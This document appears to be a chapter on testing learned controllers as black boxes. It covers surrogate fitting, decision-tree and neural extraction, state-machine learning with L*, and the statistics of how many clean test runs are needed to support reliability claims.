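Even when the best fit amplifies disturbances, a fit that damps them may be almost as good. Stern, Gunter and Work checked this for a 2015 electric sedan in *Modeling and assessing adaptive cruise control stability*. They first fitted the equation without a delay to 18 tests at speeds from 5 to 70 mph, using half of each test for training. They then fitted it again, allowing only parameters that damp disturbances.

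| Setting | Fit | k1 | k2 | h (s) | k1·h² + 2·k2·h | Speed error (m/s) | Gap error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Free | 0.0782 | 0.4445 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 1.51 |
| Shortest | Forced | 0.0002 | 0.6835 | 1.46 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 3.58 |
| Longest | Free | 0.0131 | 0.2692 | 1.69 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 3.00 |
| Longest | Forced | 0.0002 | 0.2843 | 3.51 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 6.85 |

Both forced fits stop almost exactly at the limit of 2, as one would expect if the best fit lies beyond it. At the shortest setting, the speed error rises by 26%, which is fairly strong evidence against damping. At the longest setting, it rises by only 7%, from 0.28 to 0.30 m/s. Two GPS receivers on the same car differed by 0.06 m/s on average, so a tester who looked only at speed could reasonably have concluded that the forced and unforced fits were equally good at this setting.

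The gap error shows the difference much more clearly. It more than doubles at both settings, and the increase of 3.85 m at the longest setting is about nine times the receivers' average distance error of 0.43 m. With k1 close to zero, the forced model matches the leader's speed and barely responds to the gap. A gap that is 10 m too long changes its acceleration by only 0.002 m/s². Small speed errors therefore add up without correction, and a steady error of 0.05 m/s moves the car by 3 m in one minute.

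The fit minimised only the speed error, so some other damping model might have a lower gap error than the forced model. A stricter comparison would fit both versions to speed and gap together. A tester should at least calculate the error in every output she has logged, especially one that accumulates the others.

It also helps to check whether a fit reproduces the feature that the conclusion is about. When the leader slowed, the real car dropped below the leader's lowest speed before recovering. The free fits reproduced this dip at both settings, but the forced fits did not reproduce it at either. A fit can miss the dips and still have a small average error because they take up little of the log.

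If the free and forced models had fitted equally well, the next step would have been an experiment for which their predictions differ. If both models for the longest setting started 60 m behind a leader driving at a steady 20 m/s, after a minute the free model would be 42 m behind and the forced model still about 60 m behind, so one minute of driving would be enough to choose between them.

### Decision trees and rules

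A fitted equation can represent only the kinds of behaviour its form allows. Fitting a decision tree requires weaker assumptions, so it can reveal dependencies the tester did not expect.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, grew decision trees by querying the black box as they went. An ordinary tree-growing program divides a fixed data set at every split, so each branch soon has little data. With 100 observations, four levels of even splits leave about six in each branch. Bastani and colleagues first estimated which inputs are typical. For each branch, they then generated new typical inputs that would reach it, recorded the black box's outputs, and used these input-output pairs to choose the next split. Their method requires a direct connection to the controller.

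One of their examples was a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. A program had computed it from a model estimated from random samples, so it was learned from data but was not a neural network. The extracted tree had 15 nodes and revealed two oddities in the controller. Its action depended on the cart's position, although the physics is the same everywhere on the track, and a mirror-image situation did not always produce the mirror-image push.

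Bastani and colleagues suspect that both came from the simulator. Every run started near the same position, which made position and speed so closely related that the controller could use either. The pole also usually fell to the left at first. The controller earned the full reward in that simulator, so its score did not reveal that the controller might do badly from a different start.

A strange split could also be an artefact of the tree. In this case, the researchers compared answers read off the tree, including those about symmetry, with answers computed from the controller itself, and all matched. A tester can make the same comparison by sending the controller pairs of mirrored or shifted states. She should extract several trees and trust only what they share. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly extracted trees from a model of diabetes risk, with 20,000 queries per split, on average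 only 67% of the corresponding nodes were identical.

Ordinary trees have trouble fitting the smooth responses of most vehicles and robots, because each split compares one input with one threshold and each branch ends in a fixed action. The controller from the earlier sweep, for example, follows the illustrative equation but limits its output to ±3 m/s². At one pair of speeds, a tree needs 30 branches to stay within 0.1 m/s² of the controller's output, and at other speeds all the thresholds change.

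Steps in a fitted model's output also change what the machine does. In a student project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) replaced a pole-balancing neural network with a small decision tree. Both kept the pole up in all 50 test runs, but the tree rapidly switched the direction of its push, while the network pushed smoothly. On a real machine this switching would cause extra wear, so a tester who used the tree to predict wear under the network would overestimate it.

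*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) avoids the steps when extracting rules from neural-network controllers with continuous actions. The rules form a tree in which each split compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and each branch ends in a linear equation. Such a tree can represent the ±3 m/s² controller exactly, using two splits and three branches for full braking, the car-following equation and full acceleration.

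The method also corrects for uneven logs. A controller passes through some situations, such as those near the start, far more often than others, and a plain fit would concentrate on the common ones. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues group the visited states into clusters, pick clusters with equal probability, add a little noise and query the controller for its action there. On nine simulated control tasks, they report that their rules imitated the controllers more closely than earlier methods, with fewer parameters. They score closeness of actions, task success and model size separately.

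### Neural clones

The most direct way to clone a controller is to train a new network on the logged observations and actions, a method called behaviour cloning. A sufficiently large network can match almost any log, but the tester cannot interpret its parameters, and the log does not determine how the network responds to observations it does not contain.

Much of the research on cloning comes from computer security, where an attacker copies a controller to predict or disrupt it. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks in which the attacker queries or observes a controller, trains an imitation, and uses the imitation to develop misleading inputs for the original. It also notes that there is still less research on extracting controllers trained by reinforcement learning than on extracting other neural networks.

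Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, needed only 150 observations, but they assumed that the attacker knows the reward used in training, approximately how the plant behaves, the layout of the network and the range of its parameters. They also assumed that the controller has no memory and that the attacker sees its exact inputs and outputs.

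With this knowledge, the attacker can do most of the work before seeing any data. Training tends to stop where small parameter changes no longer improve the reward, so the attacker searches for all such points and treats each as a candidate. For a pendulum controller with 11 parameters, this produced 2,047 candidates. The attacker then watched the real controller for 150 steps and discarded every candidate whose action differed from the controller's by more than 0.04 at any step. In 25 repetitions, between 1 and 13 candidates remained. In the repetition that the researchers examined closely, the better of the two remaining candidates also stayed within 0.037 of the controller's action at randomly chosen states.

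The search begins with a grid over all the network's parameters, so it cannot work for networks of ordinary size. Trying three values for each of 100 parameters would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. Someone testing a vendor's black box will also rarely know the reward or the layout. The study is therefore better evidence of how much inside knowledge can replace data than of how easily an outsider can copy a controller.

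It also shows that a model can fit the logged responses and still be inaccurate elsewhere. In a second task, a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, and the researchers allowed differences of up to 0.55 between the candidate's actions and the controller's. That is generous if, as in the standard version of this task, actions run from −1 to 1. One surviving candidate stayed within the limit at all 150 observed steps but exceeded it at other states. The observed run could not have distinguished it from the better candidates.

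### Why fidelity on the log can mislead

A fidelity score depends on how varied the logged actions are. *ReShap* (2026) fits trees and regressions to game-playing controllers. For one controller in each of two games, the recorded runs contained only one distinct action. A model that always output that action would have perfect fidelity on those runs without using the observations. In steady car following, a model that always output zero acceleration would score nearly as well. The tester should therefore report the score of the best constant action, so that readers can see how much the surrogate improves on it.

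As with the driving trees that Bewley describes, a surrogate can agree closely with the controller and still fail at the task. It can also succeed without close agreement. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate that agreed with a Ms. Pac-Man controller on 82.9% of actions but played badly. A decision tree for Road Runner scored slightly higher than its controller but agreed with it on only 54.7% of actions, so the tree may be useful for playing the game but describes the controller poorly.

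In a closed loop, the greatest danger is that a controller's small errors compound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore distinguishes the surrogate's error at states the original controller visited from the distance between the original controller's trajectory and the surrogate's own.

A car-following example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the true controller follows the illustrative equation with k1 = 0.2, and the log comes from steady driving in which the gap stays within 0.1 m of its target. A clone has learned everything correctly except that its k1 is −0.02. On the log, its acceleration is wrong by at most 0.22 × 0.1 = 0.022 m/s², which few testers would notice. But the sign is wrong, so the clone speeds up slightly when the gap is too short. Behind a leader at a steady 20 m/s, with a target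 gap of 40 m, an initial error of 0.1 m develops like this:

| Time | True controller | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 m too short | 0.1 m too short |
| 30 s | practically zero | 0.8 m too short |
| 60 s | practically zero | 9.2 m too short |
| 78 s | practically zero | hits the leader |

In this example, the clone's own feedback makes the error grow, not the car or the road, and the true controller corrects the error within seconds. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves more generally that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the plant is stable both on its own and under the original controller. More data from steady driving would not reliably help the tester, because it contains so little excitation.

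Data from the states that the surrogate will reach does help. The same paper finds that recordings with good coverage avoid compounding errors even when the plant is unstable. The tester can get such recordings by deliberately disturbing the original controller and recording how it recovers, as Al-Tamari and Kadour did by adding noise to their network's pushes. Another way is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues include in their method. The tester runs the plant with the surrogate, records the states it reaches, queries the original controller for its output in each state, adds those outputs to the training data and fits the surrogate again. In the example, the first round would produce gaps several metres too short, and the original controller's outputs for those states would immediately reveal the wrong sign.

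DAgger requires a controller that the tester can query directly, and preferably a simulator, because a half-trained clone should not drive on a public road. If the tester has only a road car, she can start runs with a gap error, as she would to reveal k1, and check whether the surrogate predicts the recovery.

Whichever data she uses, she should finish by running the surrogate and the original from the same starting state, behind the same leader, and comparing the gaps and speeds over the full length of the runs she wants to predict. If tiny differences grow quickly even between two runs of the original, the paths will never match for long, and she can instead compare the smallest gap or the hardest braking over many runs.

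## Recovering memory and modes as a state machine

A controller with memory may respond differently to the same input, depending on what it received earlier. Suppose a car-following controller normally acts on each gap reading. After one invalid reading, such as a gap of −5 m, it repeats its last action. After two invalid readings in a row, it switches off until somebody restarts it. No equation or decision tree that uses only the current reading can reproduce this, because the same invalid reading can lead to either a repeated action or a shutdown.

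The tester can describe such a controller as a state machine, which has a limited number of internal states and moves between them as inputs arrive. In a Mealy machine, the type that suits most controllers, the current state and the current input together determine the output and the next state. The example has two inputs (valid and invalid readings), three outputs (act, hold and off) and three states:

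| State | Valid reading | Invalid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | act, stay in Normal | hold, go to Warned |
| Warned | act, go back to Normal | off, go to Off |
| Off | off, stay in Off | off, stay in Off |

The tester cannot see these states directly. She can tell two of them apart only if some sequence of inputs produces different outputs from each. A state here is a mode of behaviour, and it may not correspond to any variable in the software.

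### Finding the three states with L*

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that recovers a state machine from experiments, and other researchers later adapted it to Mealy machines. Most of the experiments are output queries, in which the tester resets the controller, sends a chosen sequence of inputs and records the outputs. L* then builds a hypothesis, a machine that fits every output so far. The tester searches for a counterexample, an input sequence for which the controller and the hypothesis give different outputs. If she finds one, L* uses it to improve the hypothesis.

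L* keeps the results in an observation table. *Automata Learning* (Dengler, Apel and Hermanns, 2025) describes a version in which each state has an access word, a sequence of inputs that leads to it from the reset. The tester then sends further sequences, called test words, to tell the states apart. The table has a row for each access word and for each access word plus one more input.

V stands for a valid reading and X for an invalid one. L* starts with an empty access word and the test words V and X. The tester includes one ordinary valid reading in every reset, so the controller always has a last action to hold. She also varies the valid readings, because otherwise a new action could look the same as a held one.

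| Inputs after the reset | Output to V | Output to X | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | act | hold | first state (Normal) |
| V | act | hold | still in Normal |
| X | act | off | new state (Warned) |
| XV | act | hold | back in Normal |
| XX | off | off | new state (Off) |
| XXV | off | off | still in Off |
| XXX | off | off | still in Off |

The row for X matches no earlier state, so L* makes X an access word and adds rows for XV and XX. The row for XX is also new, so L* adds XXV and XXX. Both match Off, so every further input leads to a known state and the table is closed. L* can then read the complete machine from the table, after 14 short runs. Normal and Warned respond to a valid reading in the same way, but a single X distinguishes them because it produces a hold from Normal and a shutdown from Warned.

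A table can also close too early. If the controller switched off only after three invalid readings in a row, it would respond to V and X the same way after one invalid reading as after a reset. L* would then propose a machine with one state, which keeps holding however many invalid readings arrive. The sequence XXX is a counterexample, because this machine would produce hold, hold, hold, but the controller produces hold, hold, off. L* can then add XX as a test word. After a reset, XX produces hold, hold, but after one earlier X it produces hold, off. These are therefore two different states, and L* goes on to find all four.

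Counterexamples are often much harder to find than this. If the controller switched off after 20 invalid readings in a row, a random sequence of 20 readings, half of them invalid on average, would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of revealing this. A tester who thought to unplug the sensor for a few seconds would find it on the first attempt.

### How many states could there be?

Moore showed in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine without a known limit on its number of states. If the tester's longest run contained 1,000 inputs, a machine that counted its inputs and changed its behaviour at the 1,001st would have produced the same log.

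If the number of states in the controller has a known limit, testing can in principle prove the hypothesis correct. Vasilevskii and Chow independently developed a way to do this in the 1970s, now called the W-method. Suppose the controller has at most e more states than the hypothesis. Each test consists of the input sequence for a row of the closed table, then a sequence of up to e further inputs, then a test word. If the controller's outputs match the hypothesis's predictions on every such test, the hypothesis is correct.

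For the three-state example, this takes 2 × (2^(e+3) − 1) tests. With e = 0, these are the 14 runs that filled the table, so the tester has already ruled out every other machine with three or fewer states. Allowing for one extra state takes 30 tests, ten extra states take 16,382, and twenty take about 17 million. The number roughly doubles with each extra state because the example has two inputs. With 200 inputs, it would grow about 200-fold with each extra state.

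It is hard to choose e for a learned controller. A recurrent network that stores 100 memory values as 32-bit numbers could in theory have 2^3200 states, so the size of its memory provides no useful limit. A tester may be able to estimate e from the vendor's list of modes, but training can produce modes missing from that list. A claim that a model is correct "assuming at most two extra states" therefore depends on that assumption, which a tester should always report with the result.

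Knowing the number of states does not make identification easy either. Yannakakis (2006) illustrates this with a machine that works like a combination lock. A controller with 10 possible inputs might enter a hidden mode only if the first six inputs after a reset match one exact sequence. The mode could be accidental or deliberate. To find it, a tester would have to try up to a million sequences. At one second per input, that takes up to 69 days, even if resets take no time and the last output reveals the mode. If the sequence has 10 inputs, the tester needs up to 10 billion runs of 10 seconds each, or about 3,000 years.

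The search is shorter if the controller responds to the sequence anywhere in its input, because one long run can then contain overlapping attempts. The shortest run that includes every six-step sequence has 1,000,005 steps and takes less than 12 days. For ten-step sequences, the shortest run takes more than 300 years. Faster simulation helps, but each step added to the sequence makes the run about ten times longer, which cancels a tenfold increase in speed.

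### Checking requirements before the model is complete

A tester who only wants to know whether the controller breaks a requirement may not need the full machine. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed black-box checking for this case in 1999. It adds a model checker, a program that searches a state machine for paths that break a requirement.

Suppose the controller must never switch off after fewer than three invalid readings in a row. The model checker checks each hypothesis against this requirement as soon as L* produces it. In the three-state machine, it finds that XX leads to a shutdown, so the tester runs XX on the real controller. If the controller switches off, it violates the requirement. Otherwise the hypothesis is wrong, and L* uses the run as a counterexample to refine it. The tester needs to search more widely for differences between the hypothesis and the controller only when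 the hypothesis meets the requirement.

Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, measured how much this early checking reduces the number of queries, using 77 models of network-protocol software and embedded controllers. When the full model could be learned, black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed by an approach that checked only the final model. Most of the reduction came from the search for counterexamples, where black-box checking needed 1.9% as many test queries as the other approach, compared with 27.2% as many queries for building hypotheses.

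The method also worked on systems that were too large to learn completely. It found 94% of the violations of safety requirements in 30 models of industrial controller software. One of these models had 3,966 states, but hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to find violations of 5 of its 17 requirements. A tester can therefore use a small, wrong model to find real failures, provided that they confirm each one on the controller.

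On some of the simpler systems, the researchers compared black-box checking with tests generated directly from the requirements. Black-box checking found every violation in all 50 repetitions. The other method found violations of about 70% of the requirements, and it found them in every repetition for only about a quarter of those. Its tests could be no longer than twice the number of states in the requirement's own model, so it may have missed some violations because they needed longer sequences.

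These results probably overstate what a tester could achieve on an unknown controller. Pellen and colleagues simulated each system from a state machine that earlier researchers had learned, so the experiment left out any hidden mode that the earlier work missed. For most of the systems, they also stopped testing once the hypothesis matched the known machine, which is impossible with a real black box. Programmers wrote the original software with explicit modes, whereas a recurrent network may change its behaviour gradually and have no small state machine that fits it well.

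### Turning continuous signals into symbols

L* needs a short list of inputs, but a gap reading can take any value. Testers therefore place a mapper between the algorithm and the controller. When L* selects the input V, the mapper sends a specific reading, such as 42 m, and translates the resulting acceleration into act, hold or off. The learned machine describes only the modes, and the tester can fit a separate equation to the accelerations in each mode.

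This abstraction can hide a mode or make the controller look random. Suppose gaps below 5 m trigger a special mode. If the mapper sends only gaps between 20 and 60 m as V, the mode never appears. If it sends any valid gap at random, the same sequence of symbols triggers the mode only some of the time. The tester can find the cause by repeating the sequence with identical readings. If the outputs agree every time, the symbols are too coarse, and she should split V into two inputs.

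The mapper also fixes the length of a step. At ten readings a second, a controller that counts two invalid readings looks the same as one that waits 0.2 seconds for a valid reading. Sending the readings at a different rate would distinguish them.

Symbols that are too fine, or that describe the wrong part of the system, can produce a very large machine. In *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems*, Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a state machine for a simulated remote-controlled truck following another. The inputs were six choices for the leader, such as braking hard for half a second or holding its speed for two seconds. They divided the gap between the trucks into seven ranges for the output and added a signal for when the leader was reversing. After about 260,000 tests and 841 rounds of learning, the hypothesis had 6,011 states and was still incomplete.

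Much of the memory in this system is in the plant. The gap and the trucks' speeds depend on everything the leader has done, so a state machine for the closed loop would need many states even if the follower's controller had no memory. To find the controller's own modes, a tester should feed it observations directly if she can.

The incomplete machine was still useful for choosing probes. The researchers used it to steer sequences towards a crash, then trained recurrent networks on those sequences to predict crashes. About a fifth of the steered sequences in one large set ended in a crash, a higher share than the other methods they tried produced. Networks trained on 500 steered sequences were wrong on 5.22% of a separate test set, compared with 7.23% for networks trained on 200,000 random sequences. The comparison somewhat favours the steered sequences, because the same method generated the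 test set.

### Learning modes from existing logs

A tester who cannot send queries can still fit a state machine to recorded runs. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes a family of methods that do this by merging states. A program first arranges the runs as a tree, where runs share a path until their inputs or outputs differ. The tree reproduces the log exactly but makes no predictions beyond it. The program then merges points in the tree whose recorded continuations do not contradict each other, until no more merges are possible.

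Merging fails when the log lacks the sequence that separates two states. If the log never contains two invalid readings in a row, nothing in it rules out merging Normal and Warned, and the merged machine holds after any number of invalid readings. Such a gap is quite likely in normal operation. If one reading in 1,000 is invalid and the errors are independent, two in a row occur about once in a million readings, or once in 28 hours at ten readings a second. Some programs prioritise merges that more of the data supports, but they cannot make up for a missing sequence.

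*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ayoughi, Jodat et al., 2026) combines state merging with an automatic choice of symbols. Its method, MELA, trains a small decision tree to predict the system's mode from a single input signal and uses the tree's thresholds to divide the signal into ranges. One of the paper's systems monitors a computer network for attacks and reports modes such as Safe, Warning and Alert. The tree divided the number of traffic flows at 454 and 3,500.

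If two runs have the same symbols up to some point but then reach different modes, the ranges are probably too wide. In one illustration, values of 47 and 52 both count as medium but lead to different modes. MELA then grows a deeper tree, which might split the range at 48. If conflicts remain at the tree's maximum depth, MELA deletes the runs that cause the most. It had to delete only 0.1% of the runs in the two systems studied, the network monitor and an aircraft autopilot model.

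MELA's ranges led to machines with 49.20% fewer states and transitions on average than ranges chosen by experts. The machines were also 41.71% more accurate, where accuracy is the share of new runs that a machine reproduces from beginning to end. The ranges therefore strongly affect a machine's size and accuracy, and human judgement is not always a good way to set them.

The decision tree learns to predict the current mode, which both systems report. Most controllers output only actions, so a tester looking for hidden modes would first have to identify them by other means. MELA may also discard the evidence for a rare mode. It left out the port number of the network traffic because this was little help in predicting the mode. If one port number triggered unusual behaviour, the affected runs would look like noise, and the program might delete them. In a log of 10,000 runs, deleting 0.1% removes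 only ten, so a tester can easily examine them all by hand.

Merging can create behaviour that nobody recorded, so when the model checker finds a violation in a learned machine, Ayoughi and colleagues check whether the unmerged tree also violates the requirement. A tester who can still run the system can do better by trying the suspicious sequence on it.

### Random behaviour

Basic L* requires that the same inputs always produce the same outputs after a reset. If the controller is random, two rows of the observation table can differ by chance, and L* may then add states that the controller does not have. The tester has to repeat each sequence and compare how often each output occurs.

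An analyst who has only a log can fit a Markov chain, a state machine in which each transition has a probability. Alergia, a state-merging algorithm, arranges the logged sequences in a tree and merges two points if the frequencies of what follows them are similar enough. It then turns the combined counts into probabilities. For example, if a state led to a hold 18 times and to a shutdown twice, those transitions would have probabilities of 90% and 10%.

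Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, used Alergia to model an AI agent that works through computer tasks in many steps. They recorded 20 runs of up to 20 steps in each of 12 scenarios. The agent's actions and the computer's responses were free-form text, so a large language model first sorted them into categories and merged those with similar meanings. It then replaced each step with a pair of categories, one for the action and one for the response. From these sequences, Alergia learned one Markov chain per scenario. The chain represents memory by allowing the same pair to appear at several states if different things tend to follow it.

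Each chain describes the agent and the computer together, much as the truck model describes a controller and its plant. It shows what the agent usually does next and where its runs branch or loop, but not why the agent chose an action, a limit the researchers acknowledge for one apparently unnecessary step.

The chains were still too large to read easily, so the researchers condensed two of them, which had 57 and 41 states, to 7 states each. In one, they kept only the paths that led to success and removed the loops. In the other, they kept the most probable transitions and merged groups of states that led back to one another. The researchers warn that merging can hide an important step inside a group. A tester looking for failures also has reason to keep the improbable transitions, since these may be the dangerous ones.

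The probabilities in such a chain are rough, because twenty runs of at most 20 steps contain no more than 400 steps, or about seven for each of the 57 states. The categories also depend on the language model's judgement, so a different grouping could produce a different chain. A useful check would be to fit the chain again with new categories and new runs, and rely only on the branches and loops that appear both times.

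Delays can be random even when the outputs are not, and they sometimes reveal a mode that cannot be seen in the outputs. Dengler and colleagues point out that two states can respond to every input sequence with identical outputs but after different delays. A controller that switches to a slower backup program might behave like this. A standard statistical bound they cite implies that about 185 measurements are enough to estimate a delay's whole distribution to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

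### When resets are slow or impossible

L* needs a reset before every query, which takes almost no time in a fast simulator but is slow on a real machine. If each of the 260,000 tests on the simulated trucks had required a 10-second reset, the resets alone would have taken 30 days.

Repeated measurements make this worse, because a tester who resets each time passes through the early states far more often than necessary. Dengler and colleagues avoid the extra passes by learning the state machine first and then planning an efficient route that covers every transition often enough. In the three-state example, a tester could measure the delay in Off by putting the controller into Off once and sending 185 valid readings in a row. Resetting before each measurement would take 185 resets and 370 invalid readings to get back to Off.

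If the tester has no reset, she can sometimes use a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs show which state the controller is in afterwards. In the three-state example, a single valid reading is enough. The controller is then in Normal if it acted on the reading and in Off if it did nothing. She can continue from that state as she would after a reset.

A homing sequence cannot bring the controller back from a permanent mode. Once the example controller is in Off, no input will restart it, so a tester without a reset would learn nothing more about Normal or Warned. She should therefore save for last the inputs that seem most likely to cause a shutdown. She also needs at least a rough idea of the machine to find a homing sequence, and may have to get it from the vendor's documentation or from another copy of the controller that she can restart.

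## How strong a claim a given number of tests supports

A tester who has run a frozen controller 3,000 times without a failure knows only that it handled those 3,000 runs. To say anything about the next run, she needs either statistics or an assumption about how the controller behaves between the inputs she tried.

### What a clean record proves

Let p be the controller's failure rate per run. If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

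(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a controller passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean runs the limit is about 1 in 1,000, though the true rate may be much lower. A controller with a failure rate above the limit would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the tested controller has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

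If one run fails, a tester needs about 4,740 runs in total to claim with 95% confidence that the controller fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. At a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, that many runs would produce at most one failure 5% of the time. With two failures, she needs about 6,300 runs. She must decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose she plans 3,000 runs and will accept the controller if none fails, but after seeing one failure she extends the test to 4,740 runs and accepts if there are no more. A controller with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then has a 7.6% chance of being accepted under this procedure, instead of 5%.

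The limit depends on several assumptions, and a breach of any of them can weaken it a great deal:

| Assumption | Example of a breach | What 3,000 clean runs then show |
|---|---|---|
| The runs come from the conditions of use | Every run is on a dry road, but 5% of driving is on wet roads | A failure rate of at most 5.1%, since the controller might fail on every wet road |
| The runs are independent | A deterministic controller meets 300 traffic situations ten times each | A limit of 1%, as for 300 runs |
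| The oracle is correct | It misses half of all failures | A limit of 1 in 500 |
| Nobody retunes the controller between tests | Developers change it after each failure and start a new count | Little: if 20 versions all fail once in 1,000 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes |
| The tester does not choose when to stop | She restarts the count after each failure until she has 3,000 clean runs in a row | Almost nothing: a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs gets there after about 19,000 runs on average |

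The conditions of use are usually the hardest to get right, but well-chosen runs can help. If the tester adds 300 runs on wet roads and none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate for wet roads drops to 1%, and the most that wet roads could contribute to the overall failure rate drops from 5% to 0.05%.

### A claim about every input

The zero-failure bound does not depend on how complicated the controller is. Three thousand runs without a failure give the same limit on the failure rate for a car-following network with three inputs as for a CARLA controller whose tests each consist of 66 numbers. However, the bound still allows some failures. To claim that the action is close to a known value for every possible input, the tester has to know how much the action can change between the inputs she tests.

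Suppose the action changes by at most L per unit of input. She scales each of the d inputs to run from 0 to 1, and measures the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any one of these numbers. Each test then covers all inputs within a distance of ε/L, because the action there cannot differ from the tested action by more than ε. These inputs fill a small cube with sides of 2ε/L, so covering the whole domain takes about this many tests:

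N = (L/2ε)^d

With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, she needs 50 values of each input. That is 125,000 tests for three inputs, which is easy in a simulator. Ten inputs would need about 10^17 tests, which would take some 3,000 years at a million tests per second. Memory adds more inputs. A controller that uses its last ten observations, each with three numbers, has 30 inputs and would need about 10^51 tests.

Even the 125,000 tests prove nothing unless she knows L, and she cannot establish L from samples. The steepest change she finds between two tested inputs only shows that L is at least that large. A controller might brake fully at gaps between 42.1 and 42.2 m and behave normally at all others, and tests at every half metre would miss this. She has to find an upper limit on L another way, such as by analysing the network's weights. If the controller switches emergency braking on at a threshold, no finite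 L exists. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same objection for software in general. An engineer who overloads a bridge in a test can infer how it will behave under a lighter load, but software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so passing a severe test does not guarantee passing a mild one.

### One failure in a billion hours

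For a controller that runs continuously, we count hours instead of runs, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after t hours without failure is 3/t per hour. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion hours without failure, or some 340,000 years. They calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

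Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The same arithmetic applies to a learned controller.

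Butler and Finelli then examined whether developers could avoid the wait by extrapolating from their repairs. In one experiment, the probability that a program failed on an input dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of the 23 bugs would take more than 300,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the tester needs a long run without failures after each repair. This probably applies even more to learned controllers, because retraining changes many responses at once, as it did in Kang and colleagues' walking robot.

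Redundancy does not solve the problem either. Two controllers that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together extremely rarely if their failures were independent, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can verify independence at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independence is unlikely because an input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, and so is more likely than average to make the other fail. Two networks trained on the same data would presumably share even more weaknesses.

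The one exception is a system that receives inputs much more slowly than a tester can check them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A learned controller that sets a reservoir's outflow once a day might qualify, provided that the tester has an accurate simulator and the controller keeps no memory from day to day. Flight controls do not qualify because they receive ten or more inputs a second.

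Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. If the tester starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and has seen t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is:

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a tester should therefore give even odds that the controller will survive another 1,000. To be 95% sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, she needs 19,000 hours without a failure. A tester who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must have essentially believed that figure before she began.

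### How many miles for a car?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in their figures. The mileage a tester needs depends heavily on which of these she counts, and on how precise a claim she wants to make:

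| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most the human rate, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Lower than the human rate, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before they sell the cars.

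Much of that mileage is needed because the improvement to be detected is small. If the cars had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they were safer, allowing for up to two deaths. The estimates for crashes are much more manageable, but Thomas (2016) points out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that they hold only if the cars face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

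### Getting more from each run

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in service and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from N runs is:

estimate = (1/N)·Σ F·p(x)/q(x)

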